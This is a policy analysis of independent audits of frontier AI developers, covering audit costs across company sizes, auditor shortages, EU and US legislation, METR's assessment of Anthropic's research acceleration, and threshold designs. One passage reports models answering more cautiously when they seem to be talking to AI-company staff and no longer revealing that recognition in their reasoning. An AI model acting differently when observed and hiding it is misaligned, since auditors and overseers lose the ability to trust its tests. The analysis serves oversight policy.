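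Open-model developers also object that they can't control what others do with a model after its release, as Meta argued against SB 1047. This is a strong argument against liability for misuse, but a weaker one against an audit of whether a developer followed its own framework, because the developer writes the framework and can account for open release in it. The argument has more force against the FRONTIER Act's top tier, where an IVO would decide whether a developer's measures are adequate and might conclude that none would be enough for the open release of a very capable model.

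Investors such as the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz have argued that governments should regulate harmful uses of AI instead of the development of models. That would avoid computing thresholds and give regulators little reason to check who holds the most capable models, since a company can accumulate computing power without using it harmfully. These investors also have a financial interest in lighter rules, which raise the value of the start-ups they own.

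### What the companies' support can show

A large developer may endorse an audit law because it is worried about AI risk or because it wants to exclude rivals, and the endorsement alone is weak evidence of which motive it has. For example, suppose an observer thinks the two motives are equally likely, and expects a worried company to endorse the law 80 percent of the time and a company that wants to exclude rivals to endorse it 60 percent of the time. An endorsement then raises the probability that the company is worried from 50 percent to 57 percent.

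Suppose the company also supports exempting all of its smaller rivals. If a worried company would do this 60 percent of the time and a company that wants to exclude rivals would do it 15 percent of the time, the probability that the company is worried rises to 84 percent. Support for the exemption is more informative because it is hard to reconcile with a wish to exclude rivals. A fixed fee that only the large developers pay lowers their profits without driving any exempt rival out of the market.

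Companies could have other selfish reasons to support such a rule, however. A company might want one federal law in place of several state laws, which the FRONTIER Act would largely provide. It might hope that modest audits will prevent stricter measures, or reassure customers and investors before it sells shares. None of these motives depends on a smaller rival losing anything, so they cast doubt on the companies' sincerity but don't support the claim that audits entrench them.

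The charge of regulatory capture is weak against the Illinois audit, which covers only companies with more than $500 million in revenue. It is stronger against the FRONTIER Act's large tier, which could require an audit of a laboratory with $17 million in average annual revenue if it has also spent at least $1 billion on AI. It would be strongest against a training-compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP with no condition on company size.

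Even under the Illinois threshold, a medium-sized challenger with $600 million in revenue has to pay the same fixed audit costs as a company with $60 billion. Large developers that wanted to protect themselves from such challengers could support a generous exemption for start-ups without giving up much.

How companies act when a threshold is open to change would be better evidence of their motives than their general endorsements. If the FRONTIER Act became law, the Commerce Department would have to invite public comment before raising a threshold. A large developer that mainly wanted to burden its rivals should oppose an increase that would exempt medium-sized companies but not itself. A developer worried about risk might also oppose it, but should be willing to accept a cheaper audit for those companies instead of a full one.

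## What AI audits would cost companies of different sizes

Audits of frontier developers have no established price. The most specific figures are Brundage and colleagues' rough guesses for their four levels of audit, and they describe these guesses as highly uncertain.

| Level | What the auditor can examine | Who does the work | Duration | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One AI system, plus a few internal documents about it | One small team | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 |
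| 2 | Several systems, parts of their inner workings, samples of training logs, records of computing use, staff | An accredited lead auditor, sometimes with specialists | Months | $1 million or more |
| 3 | All models, and any process or decision | Several accredited auditors | Several years | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | All of that, plus the chips and buildings, without notice | Independent teams, probably with government help | Continuous | Several million dollars a year |

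At level 1, the auditor mostly tests the system from outside, for instance to see whether it can help with a cyberattack. The developer can switch off the system's safety filters so the auditor can see what the model does without them. At level 2, the auditor repeats some of the developer's own tests, asks staff how they make release decisions in practice, and confirms that the audited model is the one customers use. At level 3, the auditor reviews major training runs as they happen. Level 4 includes destroying sample chips to look for tampering, so a price similar to level 3's seems too low.

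Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 audits for frontier developers in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for those closest to the state of the art. Based on their figures, a smaller frontier developer would pay about half a million dollars. The price rises to several million only at the levels where an audit could reliably find a hidden training run.

Some prices already exist for a more modest kind of check. The EU's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" AI products, such as software that grades students, and BSI's *Fees for Conformity Assessment* (2025) lists what this certification company would charge to assess them. The application costs €6,535 for a company with up to ten sites, and a year's management of the certificate at least €2,720. Assessors cost €2,390 a day to examine the company's quality management system, meaning its written procedures for building and monitoring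 its products, and €4,356 a day to examine the product's technical files, data and models. (BSI was still seeking official approval to do this work when it published the list.)

If each examination took five days, the total cost would be about €43,000, or about €36,500 with the 15 percent discount BSI gives small companies. The discount does little to stop the cost from weighing more heavily on small companies, because a company with 4,000 employees has 100 times as many as one with 40. The number of days matters more, and BSI sets it partly by staff numbers and the complexity of the products.

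### Where €400,000 and 17 percent come from

European critics of the AI Act have often cited two much larger figures, a cost of 17 percent of AI spending and a cost of up to €400,000 for a small company. Both go back to *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), written for the European Commission, but neither is the price of an outside audit.

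For the 17 percent, Renda and colleagues took a typical AI product that cost €170,000 to develop and estimated what a company would spend to meet five requirements:

- accuracy and robustness, €10,733
- human oversight, €7,764
- record-keeping, €4,390
- information for users, €3,627
- training data, €2,763

The total is €29,277, or 17 percent of the €170,000 development cost. This assumes that the company was doing none of the work already. Allowing for existing practice and learning over time, the study projected that costs in 2025 would be around 36 percent lower, or about 11 percent of the development cost. Outside certification of the product would add €16,800 to €23,000. The study left out legal advice, which small companies more often have to buy.

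These percentages are almost no guide to a frontier developer's costs. If a product cost €170 million to develop and the same tasks cost ten times as much as in the study, those tasks would account for 0.17 percent of the development cost.

Mueller (2021), in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, put the Act's cost at €31 billion over five years. *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), a reply from the research institute CEPS, argues that Mueller probably reached this total by applying 17 percent to all AI investment. The 17 percent came from a study led by CEPS, which assumed that only 10 percent of AI systems would count as high-risk. CEPS is right about this, but the study's conclusion describes the 17 percent as a share of "total AI investment cost", which made the mistake easy to make.

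The €400,000 is probably the study's highest estimate for setting up a new quality management system plus one year's maintenance. The study puts setup at €193,000 to €330,000 and maintenance at €71,400 a year, so the highest total is €401,400. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports that Commission staff said including this cost would be misleading, because most companies making AI systems already have a quality management system. Mueller defended including it.

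Mueller has the stronger argument on the question of entry, because a newcomer is the company least likely to have such a system. Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, calculated that in the worst case the cost would cut the profit of an average small or medium-sized company, with €10 million in turnover and a 10 percent margin, by 40 percent in the first year. Maintenance alone would take about 7 percent of the same profit in later years.

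Renda and colleagues wrote that the one-off expense might deter new entrants from developing high-risk AI while affecting existing companies less, although they warned against overstating the harm. They cited a lower estimate of €80,000 to €160,000 for an organization with 100 employees. *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance*, a report for the UK government, criticizes the study for calculating only total compliance costs, not any disproportionate effect on small companies. Renda's study discusses small companies at some length, but it doesn't estimate how many would stay out of the market.

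### How the burden changes with size

Estimates for large general-purpose models are very different. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of complying with the strictest version of the EU rules then under negotiation. The nonprofit wanted strict rules, and its estimates are three years old, but it published its assumptions.

| Training compute | Investment in the model | Internal testing | External evaluation | Documents and quality system | Total as share of investment |
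|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | €61 million | €362,500 | €101,162 | €360,000 | 1.34% |
| 10^25 operations | €234 million | about €483,000 | €137,948 | €360,000 | 0.42% |
| 10^26 operations | €1,993 million | €644,042 | €410,201 | €360,000 | 0.07% |

The internal testing figure assumes that five extra employees on San Francisco salaries work for three months on the smallest model, and that each tenfold increase in computing lengthens the work by a third. Documents are assumed to cost the same for every model. These assumptions guarantee that the cost is regressive. From the smallest model to the largest, investment grows 33-fold, but the total cost of compliance grows only 1.7-fold.

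The shares are also low because The Future Society counted the full purchase price of the chips, which can train other models later. At the illustrative rental price used earlier, $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million. The Future Society also allowed €41 million for staff. If euros and dollars are treated as equal, compliance would still be a small share of the combined cost, about 0.8 percent instead of 0.07 percent.

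A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the choice of measure. Suppose a demanding audit costs $5 million a year. A small laboratory has an annual budget of $20 million and revenue of $2 million. A challenger spends $1 billion over three years and earns $50 million. A leading developer spends $10 billion and earns $5 billion over the same period. (The last two sit at the thresholds of the FRONTIER Act's two upper tiers.)

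| | Small laboratory | Challenger | Leading developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly spending | $20 million | $333 million | $3.3 billion |
| Yearly revenue | $2 million | $17 million | $1.7 billion |
| **Same fee for all** | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| Share of spending | 25% | 1.5% | 0.15% |
| Share of revenue | 250% | 30% | 0.3% |
| **Fee grows with size** | $1.2 million | $5 million | $15.8 million |
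| Share of spending | 6% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Share of revenue | 61% | 30% | 0.9% |

A leading developer would probably pay more than $5 million because it has more models and staff to examine. In the lower half of the table, fees are assumed to grow with the square root of spending, so a company that spends ten times as much pays about 3.2 times the fee. This assumption roughly fits the few figures available. In The Future Society's estimates, external evaluation costs 4.1 times as much for 33 times the investment, compared with 5.7 times under the square-root assumption. Ewens and colleagues found that a company with ten times the public float pays about 2.9 times as much for Section 404. Both multiples are below the square root, which suggests that real fees might be slightly more regressive than those in the table.

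The challenger's audit burden is three to ten times the leader's as a share of spending, and 30 to 100 times as a share of revenue. For a company that spends heavily before it earns much, spending is the better guide to whether it can pay, because investors have already supplied the money. Revenue becomes more informative when investors stop supplying it, but at that point a company that earns $17 million a year and spends $333 million has a bigger problem covering its other expenses than paying for an audit.

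The audit would be a severe burden for the small laboratory, but no current law would require it to buy one, because it couldn't afford the training run that would bring it under the Illinois law or the FRONTIER Act. The 25 percent figure is a reason not to extend deep audits to every company, but it doesn't count against the current rules.

The fee is only part of the cost. In the first year of Section 404, attestation fees made up about 30 percent of what large companies spent on compliance. At that ratio, if the challenger paid a $5 million fee for an AI audit, it would spend about $17 million in all, or 5 percent of its yearly spending. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, says auditors primarily need access to people, since a million documents are as useless to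 them as none. In a small company, the people auditors need are likely to be the ones building the next model.

### Computing power as the larger barrier

Computing power costs far more than an audit. Renting enough for one run of 10^26 operations would cost $140 million, 28 times the price of the $5 million audit. The Future Society estimated that buying the chips and other hardware for a model of that size would cost about €1.9 billion. If the challenger paid for the audit entirely by renting less computing power, it would give up at most 1.5 percent of its yearly spending, which would hardly change the model it could train. If a company can't enter the frontier market today, the obstacle is almost certainly getting chips rather than paying for audits.

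The cost of an audit still matters because, as the model of free entry showed, even a modest fixed cost can keep a barely profitable firm out of the market. Investors also see spending on audits differently from spending on computing power, because computing power produces something to sell and an audit may not.

As computing gets cheaper, the same audit will add a larger percentage to the cost of a run. If the price per operation fell by 90 percent, a run of 10^26 operations would cost $14 million, and a $5 million audit would add 36 percent to it. Far more companies could then afford such a run, though the revenue and spending conditions in American rules would exempt most of them from the audit.

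The challenger spends about $6.4 million a week, so even now it would lose more than the audit fee if it had to leave its staff and chips idle for one week while it waited for an auditor. How long companies wait depends on how many auditors there are.

### A shortage of auditors

Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people outside the AI companies worked full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI. METR, one of the best-known nonprofit evaluators, had between 21 and 50 employees, and Apollo Research, which specializes in deceptive behavior by AI, had 15 to 20. The UK government's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff, but developers can't simply hire it.

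Suppose, for illustration, that 150 specialists are available for hire. If a level 2 audit takes eight of them six months, all 150 can complete about 37 audits a year. If a level 3 audit occupies 25 of them permanently, they can serve six companies, the number that signed the White House accord. Brundage and colleagues also thought that auditors could not immediately meet demand for the deepest audits from every frontier developer, but could probably provide broad coverage at the lower levels with more recruitment.

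Recruitment is difficult because auditors need much the same skills as the people they audit. Chiodo argues that an audit team must include every role on the development team, since it can't audit work it doesn't understand. The Future Society based its salary estimate for a model-testing specialist, about €425,000 a year, on an Anthropic job advertisement. At that rate, €5 million would pay fewer than 12 specialists for a year, before any spending on computing power or office space. When auditors are scarce, a leading developer can outbid a challenger for the same team, so the same audit requirement would burden the challenger more.

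Leading developers also start with better connections to auditors. According to Brundage and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic have continuing relationships with outside evaluators and government institutes, while Meta, Mistral and xAI have been less consistent. An auditor that already knows a company's systems needs less time to prepare, and a newcomer has to pay for that preparation. But the newcomer benefits from methods that earlier clients paid auditors to develop.

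Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the top companies. METR says it takes no money from frontier developers, but people move between evaluators and developers, and one Anthropic employee had recently left to join METR. Stricter conflict-of-interest rules would make audits more credible but reduce the number of people allowed to do them, because many experts own shares in frontier companies, and those shares are hard to sell while the companies are private.

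Financial auditing has a rule of thumb that no client should provide more than 10 or 15 percent of an auditor's fees. An auditor whose only clients were frontier developers that paid equal fees would need at least seven of them to stay under 15 percent. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors could take other kinds of clients. The limit gives auditors one reason to welcome small developers, whose fees would make auditors less dependent on the largest developers.

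### Licenses and contracts

Governments could restrict the work to licensed auditors, as the FRONTIER Act would for its top tier. The White House accord has no such rule. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified or what counts as independent, so two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) argues that rules would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Desai's company sells AI audits and the second article was written by an auditor, so both would probably gain from stricter qualifications. The argument is still sound, since without a minimum standard the price of an audit can fall simply because auditors do less.

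Licensing auditors would probably raise audit prices at first by keeping some auditors out. Renda and colleagues expected this in Europe, where qualified certifiers were "in extremely short supply" and the cost of training and equipment could exclude smaller ones. Brundage and colleagues propose, as a compromise, letting people without accreditation, including university researchers, do limited technical work under an accredited lead auditor.

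Lawsuits may be a further obstacle. Auditors have far less money than the companies they examine, and a developer whose share price fell after a critical report might sue. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditors would sensibly refuse to audit the riskiest systems. They suggest legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, as long as at least one of the auditor and the developer remains responsible.

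A small company may need an audit even if the law exempts it, because a customer can demand one in a contract. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits of the AI they buy, especially for health and defense. They also expect insurers to give businesses a reason to prefer audited models. Renda and colleagues write that manufacturers often build another company's AI into their own products, and that their compliance cost then depends partly on whether the supplier has a certificate. A manufacturer would therefore have good reason to ask for one.

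Little evidence exists yet on how often buyers pass audit demands down to small AI suppliers. Such audits would probably cost closer to BSI's list prices than to $5 million. But Brundage and colleagues accept that some start-ups unable to manage even a level 1 audit might decide not to launch their products.

### What could make audits cheaper

Renda and colleagues expected competition among certifiers to lower prices until small and large companies faced nearly the same cost relative to their investment. Two decades of Sarbanes-Oxley audits give little support to the prediction that relative costs would even out. Renda and colleagues also suggested that small companies share testing systems and legal advice, which would let them spread some fixed costs as large companies already do.

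Software can take over some of the routine work. One early tool checks whether a developer has changed the model behind its public service, so that an auditor knows when an old report is out of date. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes frontier audits, has built another for judging the quality of the tests that companies run on their own models. In *The Launch of AVERI*, its cofounder Brundage wants audits to become much more efficient but expects that the best ones will always need money, computing power and skilled labor. Brundage and colleagues add that auditors may use what they save to test more thoroughly as the risks grow.

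AI systems may also become harder to audit. Krywko reports that Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, gave models the same tasks while changing who they appeared to be talking to. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to be an employee of an AI company. The differences were small on average, but newer models no longer reveal in their written reasoning that they have recognized the person. If a model behaves better for an auditor than for a customer, cheap outside tests are less reliable, and auditors need the deeper access that makes an audit expensive.

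Accepting one audit in several countries could save companies more than any tool. Suppose three governments each require a $5 million audit, and 70 percent of the work is the same in all three. Separate audits cost $15 million, while one full audit and two supplements of $1.5 million each cost $8 million. The $7 million saved is 2.1 percent of yearly spending for the challenger in the example and 0.2 percent for the leading developer, so shared recognition would reduce the regressive part of the burden. Brundage and colleagues propose an oversight body whose standards several governments would endorse. BSI's price list applies a similar idea on a smaller scale, as a company that already holds a certificate under the international standard for managing AI can need fewer days of assessment.

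Governments could also change who pays. At level 3, Brundage and colleagues would not allow a developer to pay its own auditor, and they mention an industry-wide levy as one alternative. If the three companies in the example funded three $5 million audits through a levy proportional to spending, each would pay 0.4 percent of its spending. The small laboratory would owe about $81,000, the challenger $1.4 million and the leading developer $13.6 million. The total cost would be the same, but the fee would no longer be regressive. Each company would still have to provide staff time for its audit.

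## Whether scaled duties can still reveal concentrated AI power

Exempting small developers from audits does little to hide the concentration of AI power if audits of the large ones show who holds it. For each developer, an observer would need at least five facts, confirmed by somebody outside the company:

- who owns it and who controls it
- how much of the world's AI computing power it owns or rents
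- what it does with models it has not released
- how many people, businesses and government agencies rely on its models
- how much AI speeds up its own research

The speed of research matters because a company that improves its models faster than its rivals can pull ahead without buying more chips. The public may not find out until the company releases a model.

### What the audits look for

Current audit rules mainly require auditors to check whether a developer follows its own plan for avoiding catastrophes. The table compares the five facts with the information that would be collected under the FRONTIER Act, based on the July text of the U.S. House bill.

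| Fact | What developers would report | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Large developers list their main owners | None, but a fine of $10,000 a day for false information |
| Computing power | No totals | None |
| Use of unreleased models | Large developers summarize the catastrophic risks for the government | Auditor checks whether the company followed its own plan; at very large developers, an IVO also judges the risks |
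| Reach | Intended uses, languages and release dates, but no user numbers | None |
| Faster research through AI | Nothing specific | Only where it affects catastrophic risk |

The bill counts a risk as catastrophic only if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Damage excludes any fall in the value of rivals' shares, and the definition leaves out lawful activity by the federal government. Gradually acquiring most of the world's AI computing power would not count as a catastrophic risk, so an auditor could give a clean report to a company that was about to dominate the industry.

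Developers would have to publish a report on a model only when they make it available to others. A company that kept its best model for its own research would never have to publish a report on it, although a large developer would still send the government summaries of the risks.

The list of owners also doesn't cover supply contracts, even though a cloud company that supplies all of a laboratory's chips may have more influence over it than a shareholder with 5 percent. The bill doesn't apply at all to a company that owns huge data centers but trains no frontier model.

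### What outside access to Anthropic added

One of the five facts has recently had a serious outside check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute and staffing. Chan and Huamani point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that information about AI and its risks has come mainly from the companies themselves.

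METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration.

In its public August report, Anthropic said AI had less than doubled the speed of its research. METR also read a private version, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes as less certain. The central estimate there was a speedup of just under two times. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one indicator in the private version.

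A measurement of 1.97 is hardly different from one of 2, but Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to the research, as Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic said in an early November securities filing that it might be about to meet its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks the company has probably crossed it already.

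Access to unreleased models also affected estimates of how quickly AI progress is accelerating. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could support the argument that Anthropic's rate of progress had barely changed apart from a single jump. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration on a combined index of benchmarks from about 1.7 to 1.9. That increase is weaker evidence than it appears, because other reasonable assumptions put the acceleration anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9.

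An outside evaluator can also stop a company from relying on weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) criticized Anthropic's February report for relying too much on a staff survey with a small sample. In October, employees answering informal polls said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence because a researcher who finishes a task sooner may still have to wait for a training run.

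The assessment took about 27 weeks of one person's time, which would cost around €225,000 at The Future Society's salary estimate for a model-testing specialist. The figure leaves out Anthropic's staff time. METR already knew the company, relied on records Anthropic supplied, and did not ask to use the unreleased models. Even so, checking how fast a company's research is moving seems far cheaper than ruling out a hidden training run.

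### What the redactions withheld

Outsiders can't check METR's conclusions because Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything that was not public, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts, and details of the bottlenecks that might slow research. Those details would be particularly useful to anyone monitoring AI power, because bottlenecks affect whether the company's lead will keep growing.

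Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and improving capabilities. The check would have verified a second kind of information relevant to AI power, though not the company's total computing power.

Anthropic said the redacted information could help other developers move faster. This concern is reasonable, but it also implies that the information is part of the company's advantage. Publishing it might reduce the concentration of AI power by helping rivals catch up, but it might also speed up a race that Anthropic's chief executive wants to slow.

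Showing the evidence to a government in confidence would avoid most of that conflict. A committee of the British House of Commons asked for the full report, and Anthropic refused in a letter dated December 4, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). Anthropic acknowledged in the letter that withholding the information makes METR's work hard to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that commercial sensitivity does not rule out confidential disclosure, and asked for a copy by December 11.

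Voluntary access has other weaknesses. METR acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies if it criticized redactions. It also disclosed that a team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without the conflict had reviewed that person's work. A company can also refuse an evaluator. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined in September to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute.

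The FRONTIER Act would give auditors a legal right to the information they reasonably need, but its rules on redaction are less clear. One provision requires a developer that redacts a publication to send the Commerce Department an unredacted copy, while another gives officials access to the compliance audit report only in redacted form. If the second provision prevails, the government could know less about a large developer than the auditor the developer pays.

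Even a full report on one company would not show how far ahead it is. Suppose a leading developer is four months ahead of a rival and doubles its rate of progress. If the rival's rate stays the same, a year later the leader will be ahead by 16 months of progress at the old rate. If the rival also doubles its rate, the gap stays at four months of progress at the old rate, and the rival needs only two months to reach the leader's current position. An evaluator needs the same measurements from both companies to tell these cases apart.

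### Why checking a few companies might be enough

Few companies can hold a large share of AI power, so a government may need to check only those few. Suppose ten developers use 40, 25, 15, 8, 5, 3, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 percent of all AI computing power. Auditing the largest three would confirm 80 percent of the total. If concentration is measured by adding the squares of the shares, those three account for 96 percent of the result. Bank regulators rely on the same principle when they audit the controls of only the 7 percent of banks that hold 89 percent of bank assets.

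Calculating a share also requires a reliable total. Suppose the seven smaller developers report 20 units of computing power between them but use 60. The total is then 140 units instead of 100, and the largest audited developer has 29 percent instead of 40. If all 40 unreported units belong to the developer that reported 8, that unaudited developer has 48 units and is the largest in the world.

A developer would find it hard to hide a large AI project from chip suppliers, power companies and investors. A more realistic danger is that the government knows about a powerful developer but the law classifies it as small.

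### Powerful companies that count as small

A laboratory that raised billions of dollars and rented as much computing power as the leading companies, but sold nothing, would need no audit under the Illinois law, because the law's size test counts only revenue. The FRONTIER Act also tests spending, but a developer counts as large only if it exceeds both the revenue and spending thresholds, so a laboratory with no revenue could spend $20 billion and remain in the lowest tier. It would not have to hire an auditor, list its owners or summarize how it uses its models internally, and if it released nothing, it would not have to publish any model reports. Its main remaining duty would be to report critical safety incidents.

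Sparing small developers a heavy cost does not justify this gap, because a $5 million audit would add only 0.25 percent to the costs of a laboratory that spends $2 billion a year. Lawmakers could close the gap by dropping the revenue test or by requiring an audit when a developer exceeds either threshold, as Anthropic's June proposal would. With the second option, they would have to count only revenue from AI, or the audit would also cover large companies that do little AI work.

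Dividing a business between companies can have a similar effect. Suppose one company trains models, another sells access to them, and neither controls the other. If the seller pays by investing in the trainer instead of buying a license, the trainer has no revenue and the seller has never trained a frontier model, so neither counts as a large frontier developer. The FRONTIER Act adds together companies under common control, but its definition of an affiliate refers only to control "through an intermediary". Read literally, that might leave out a parent that controls its subsidiary directly, which is presumably a drafting mistake.

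Minority investors are harder to deal with, because one investor might own 30 percent of each of three laboratories and supply their chips without controlling any of them. Counting the three together would treat independent rivals as one company. A public register of large stakes and supply contracts would reveal the connection without requiring an audit of each laboratory.

A developer can also matter because of who uses its models. Suppose a company with $30 million in revenue supplies the system that a government uses to select people for investigation. The system may affect millions of people, but thresholds based on revenue, spending or training compute might not cover the company. The FRONTIER Act would also let a developer delay publishing its report on a model released confidentially for security reasons, as long as the Commerce Department receives the report.

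The agency that buys the system is better placed to require an audit. If a $500,000 audit is a condition of a $20 million contract, the supplier can include the cost in its bid, which would rise by 2.5 percent. Small bidders would be at less of a disadvantage if the agency paid for the audit separately, and only for the winner. But an agency that misuses AI has little reason to order an audit that would expose the misuse, so the auditor should also report to someone outside the agency.

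### Stopping short of the threshold

Thresholds also give companies a reason to stay small. In France, many labor laws take effect when a firm reaches 50 employees. Firms of that size had to set up a works council, for example, and faced stricter rules on collective layoffs. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) found that unusually many French firms had just under 50 employees between 1995 and 2007, and unusually few had just over.

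They used a model in which better managers run larger firms. Without the rules, a firm keeps hiring until another employee would no longer add to its profit. The rules make it more profitable for some firms that would have grown a little past 50 employees to stop at 49. The researchers estimated that the rules cost firms above the threshold about as much as a 2.3 percent tax on labor. They put the loss at 3.4 percent of GDP given how rigid French wages were, and at 1.3 percent if wages could fall freely. Workers lost the most and large firms lost somewhat less, while small firms gained because they were exempt and paid lower wages.

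AI developers near a revenue threshold would probably respond less. The French rules raised the cost of every employee, whereas an audit is largely a fixed cost. A laboratory that has already spent $1 billion is unlikely to turn away customers to avoid a $5 million audit, because its investors are waiting for it to earn money.

Staying under a computing threshold would be much easier. A developer planning a training run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations could stop at 0.99 × 10^26, save about $29 million at the rental price used earlier, and get a slightly weaker model. It would then avoid both reports and audits, so the government would get no information about the run from either. A regulator who could see declared totals for every large run could check whether unusually many runs fell just below the threshold, as researchers did with public float.

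### Comparing the designs

The designs differ in what they cost smaller developers and in which powerful companies they could miss.

| Design | Burden on smaller developers | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue threshold | None until they cross it, then a full audit | Laboratories that sell little |
| Spending threshold | Falls on companies with money to spend | Powerful models that are cheap to train |
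| Computing threshold for each run | Could reach start-ups as computing gets cheaper | Companies with many runs just below it |
| Gradual phase-in | Grows with the company | Details that only a deep audit would find |
| Brief disclosure by all, audits of the largest | Staff time for a short report | False reports from unaudited companies |
| Random audits | Low on average, high for those selected | Most false reports in any one year |
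| Audits paid for by large companies | Staff time | Depends on who gets audited |

Spending is the best single measure of size for this purpose, because it reflects what a company can do before it has customers. Total computing power would be better if someone could verify it cheaply. The usual threshold applies to each model separately, so a company that trained eight models with 0.9 × 10^26 operations each would have used 7.2 × 10^26 without counting as a frontier developer. A threshold on total yearly computing would cover this company and could also count the computing it uses for experiments and for running its models.

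A gradual phase-in removes the reason to stop growing at a particular size. A law could require every developer to spend 0.15 percent of its yearly AI spending on outside checks. In the earlier cost example, the small laboratory would pay $30,000, the challenger $500,000 and the leading developer $5 million. The challenger's share would pay for a basic audit of one system, while the small laboratory's would cover little more than an accountant's review of its invoices, which may be all that its size justifies.

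Brief disclosures from everyone would supply the missing total. If the report took 100 hours at $200 an hour, it would cost $20,000, or 0.1 percent of the small laboratory's budget. The SEC's forecast for Section 404 is a reason to distrust such estimates, but even a report that cost ten times as much would take 1 percent of the budget. Regulators could check the reports against sales records from the few companies that supply or rent out large numbers of AI chips.

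Random audits would give small developers some reason to report honestly. Suppose a regulator audits four of 40 small developers each year at $500,000 each, an average of $50,000 per developer. Each developer then has a 41 percent chance of being audited at least once in five years. If an audit finds only half of all false reports, a developer that files them has a 5 percent chance of being caught in any one year. At the FRONTIER Act's rate of $10,000 a day, the fine for a year of false reporting would be $3.65 million, so the expected fine is only about $180,000. That would hardly deter a company trying to hide a project worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Choosing which companies to audit partly by looking for suspicious chip purchases would raise the chance of discovery.

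A levy on large companies could pay for these audits, so that no small developer faced a sudden $500,000 bill. The four audits would cost $2 million a year, which is 0.01 percent of the combined $20 billion that six companies the size of the leading developer in the example spend annually. The government should choose the auditors and receive the reports, because large companies that pay for audits of their rivals might otherwise expect to see the results.

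Combining these designs would probably work better than using any one alone. All developers above a low computing threshold could file a brief report, and the levy could pay for random audits of a few of them. Developers above a spending threshold could receive regular audits covering all five facts. This would cost small developers little, but a dishonest one would have a fair chance of escaping notice for several years.

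### The case against any exemption

The strongest argument against exemptions is that a company has to report its own size before anyone can decide whether to exempt it. If nobody checks that report, the exemption relies on the kind of unverified claim that audits are supposed to replace. Audited financial statements would help verify revenue, but private companies don't always have them, and the statements needn't show AI spending separately.

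AI companies can also grow faster than the audit schedule allows for. Suppose a new laboratory spends $100 million a month and earns enough to meet the FRONTIER Act's revenue test. It reaches $1 billion in spending after ten months and then has 90 days to hire an auditor. If the audit takes six months, the first report arrives 19 months after the laboratory started. If its models improve at twice the earlier rate, as METR estimated for Anthropic, the laboratory will by then have made more than three years of progress at the earlier rate. Annual audits of large companies can also lag behind their growth, which is a reason to update a few important figures more often than the full audit.

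A rule without exemptions would also be simpler, and no company would gain by splitting up or by stopping training at 0.99 × 10^26 operations. But auditing every company in depth could push small laboratories to close or sell themselves to large ones, and the few qualified auditors would have less time for the companies with the most computing power.

These arguments support checking every developer's size more strongly than they support auditing every developer in full. An accountant could compare a company's reported revenue, AI spending and computing use with its bank records and invoices without examining any of its models. This check would miss computing power that an investor provided for free, unless the investor also had to report it.
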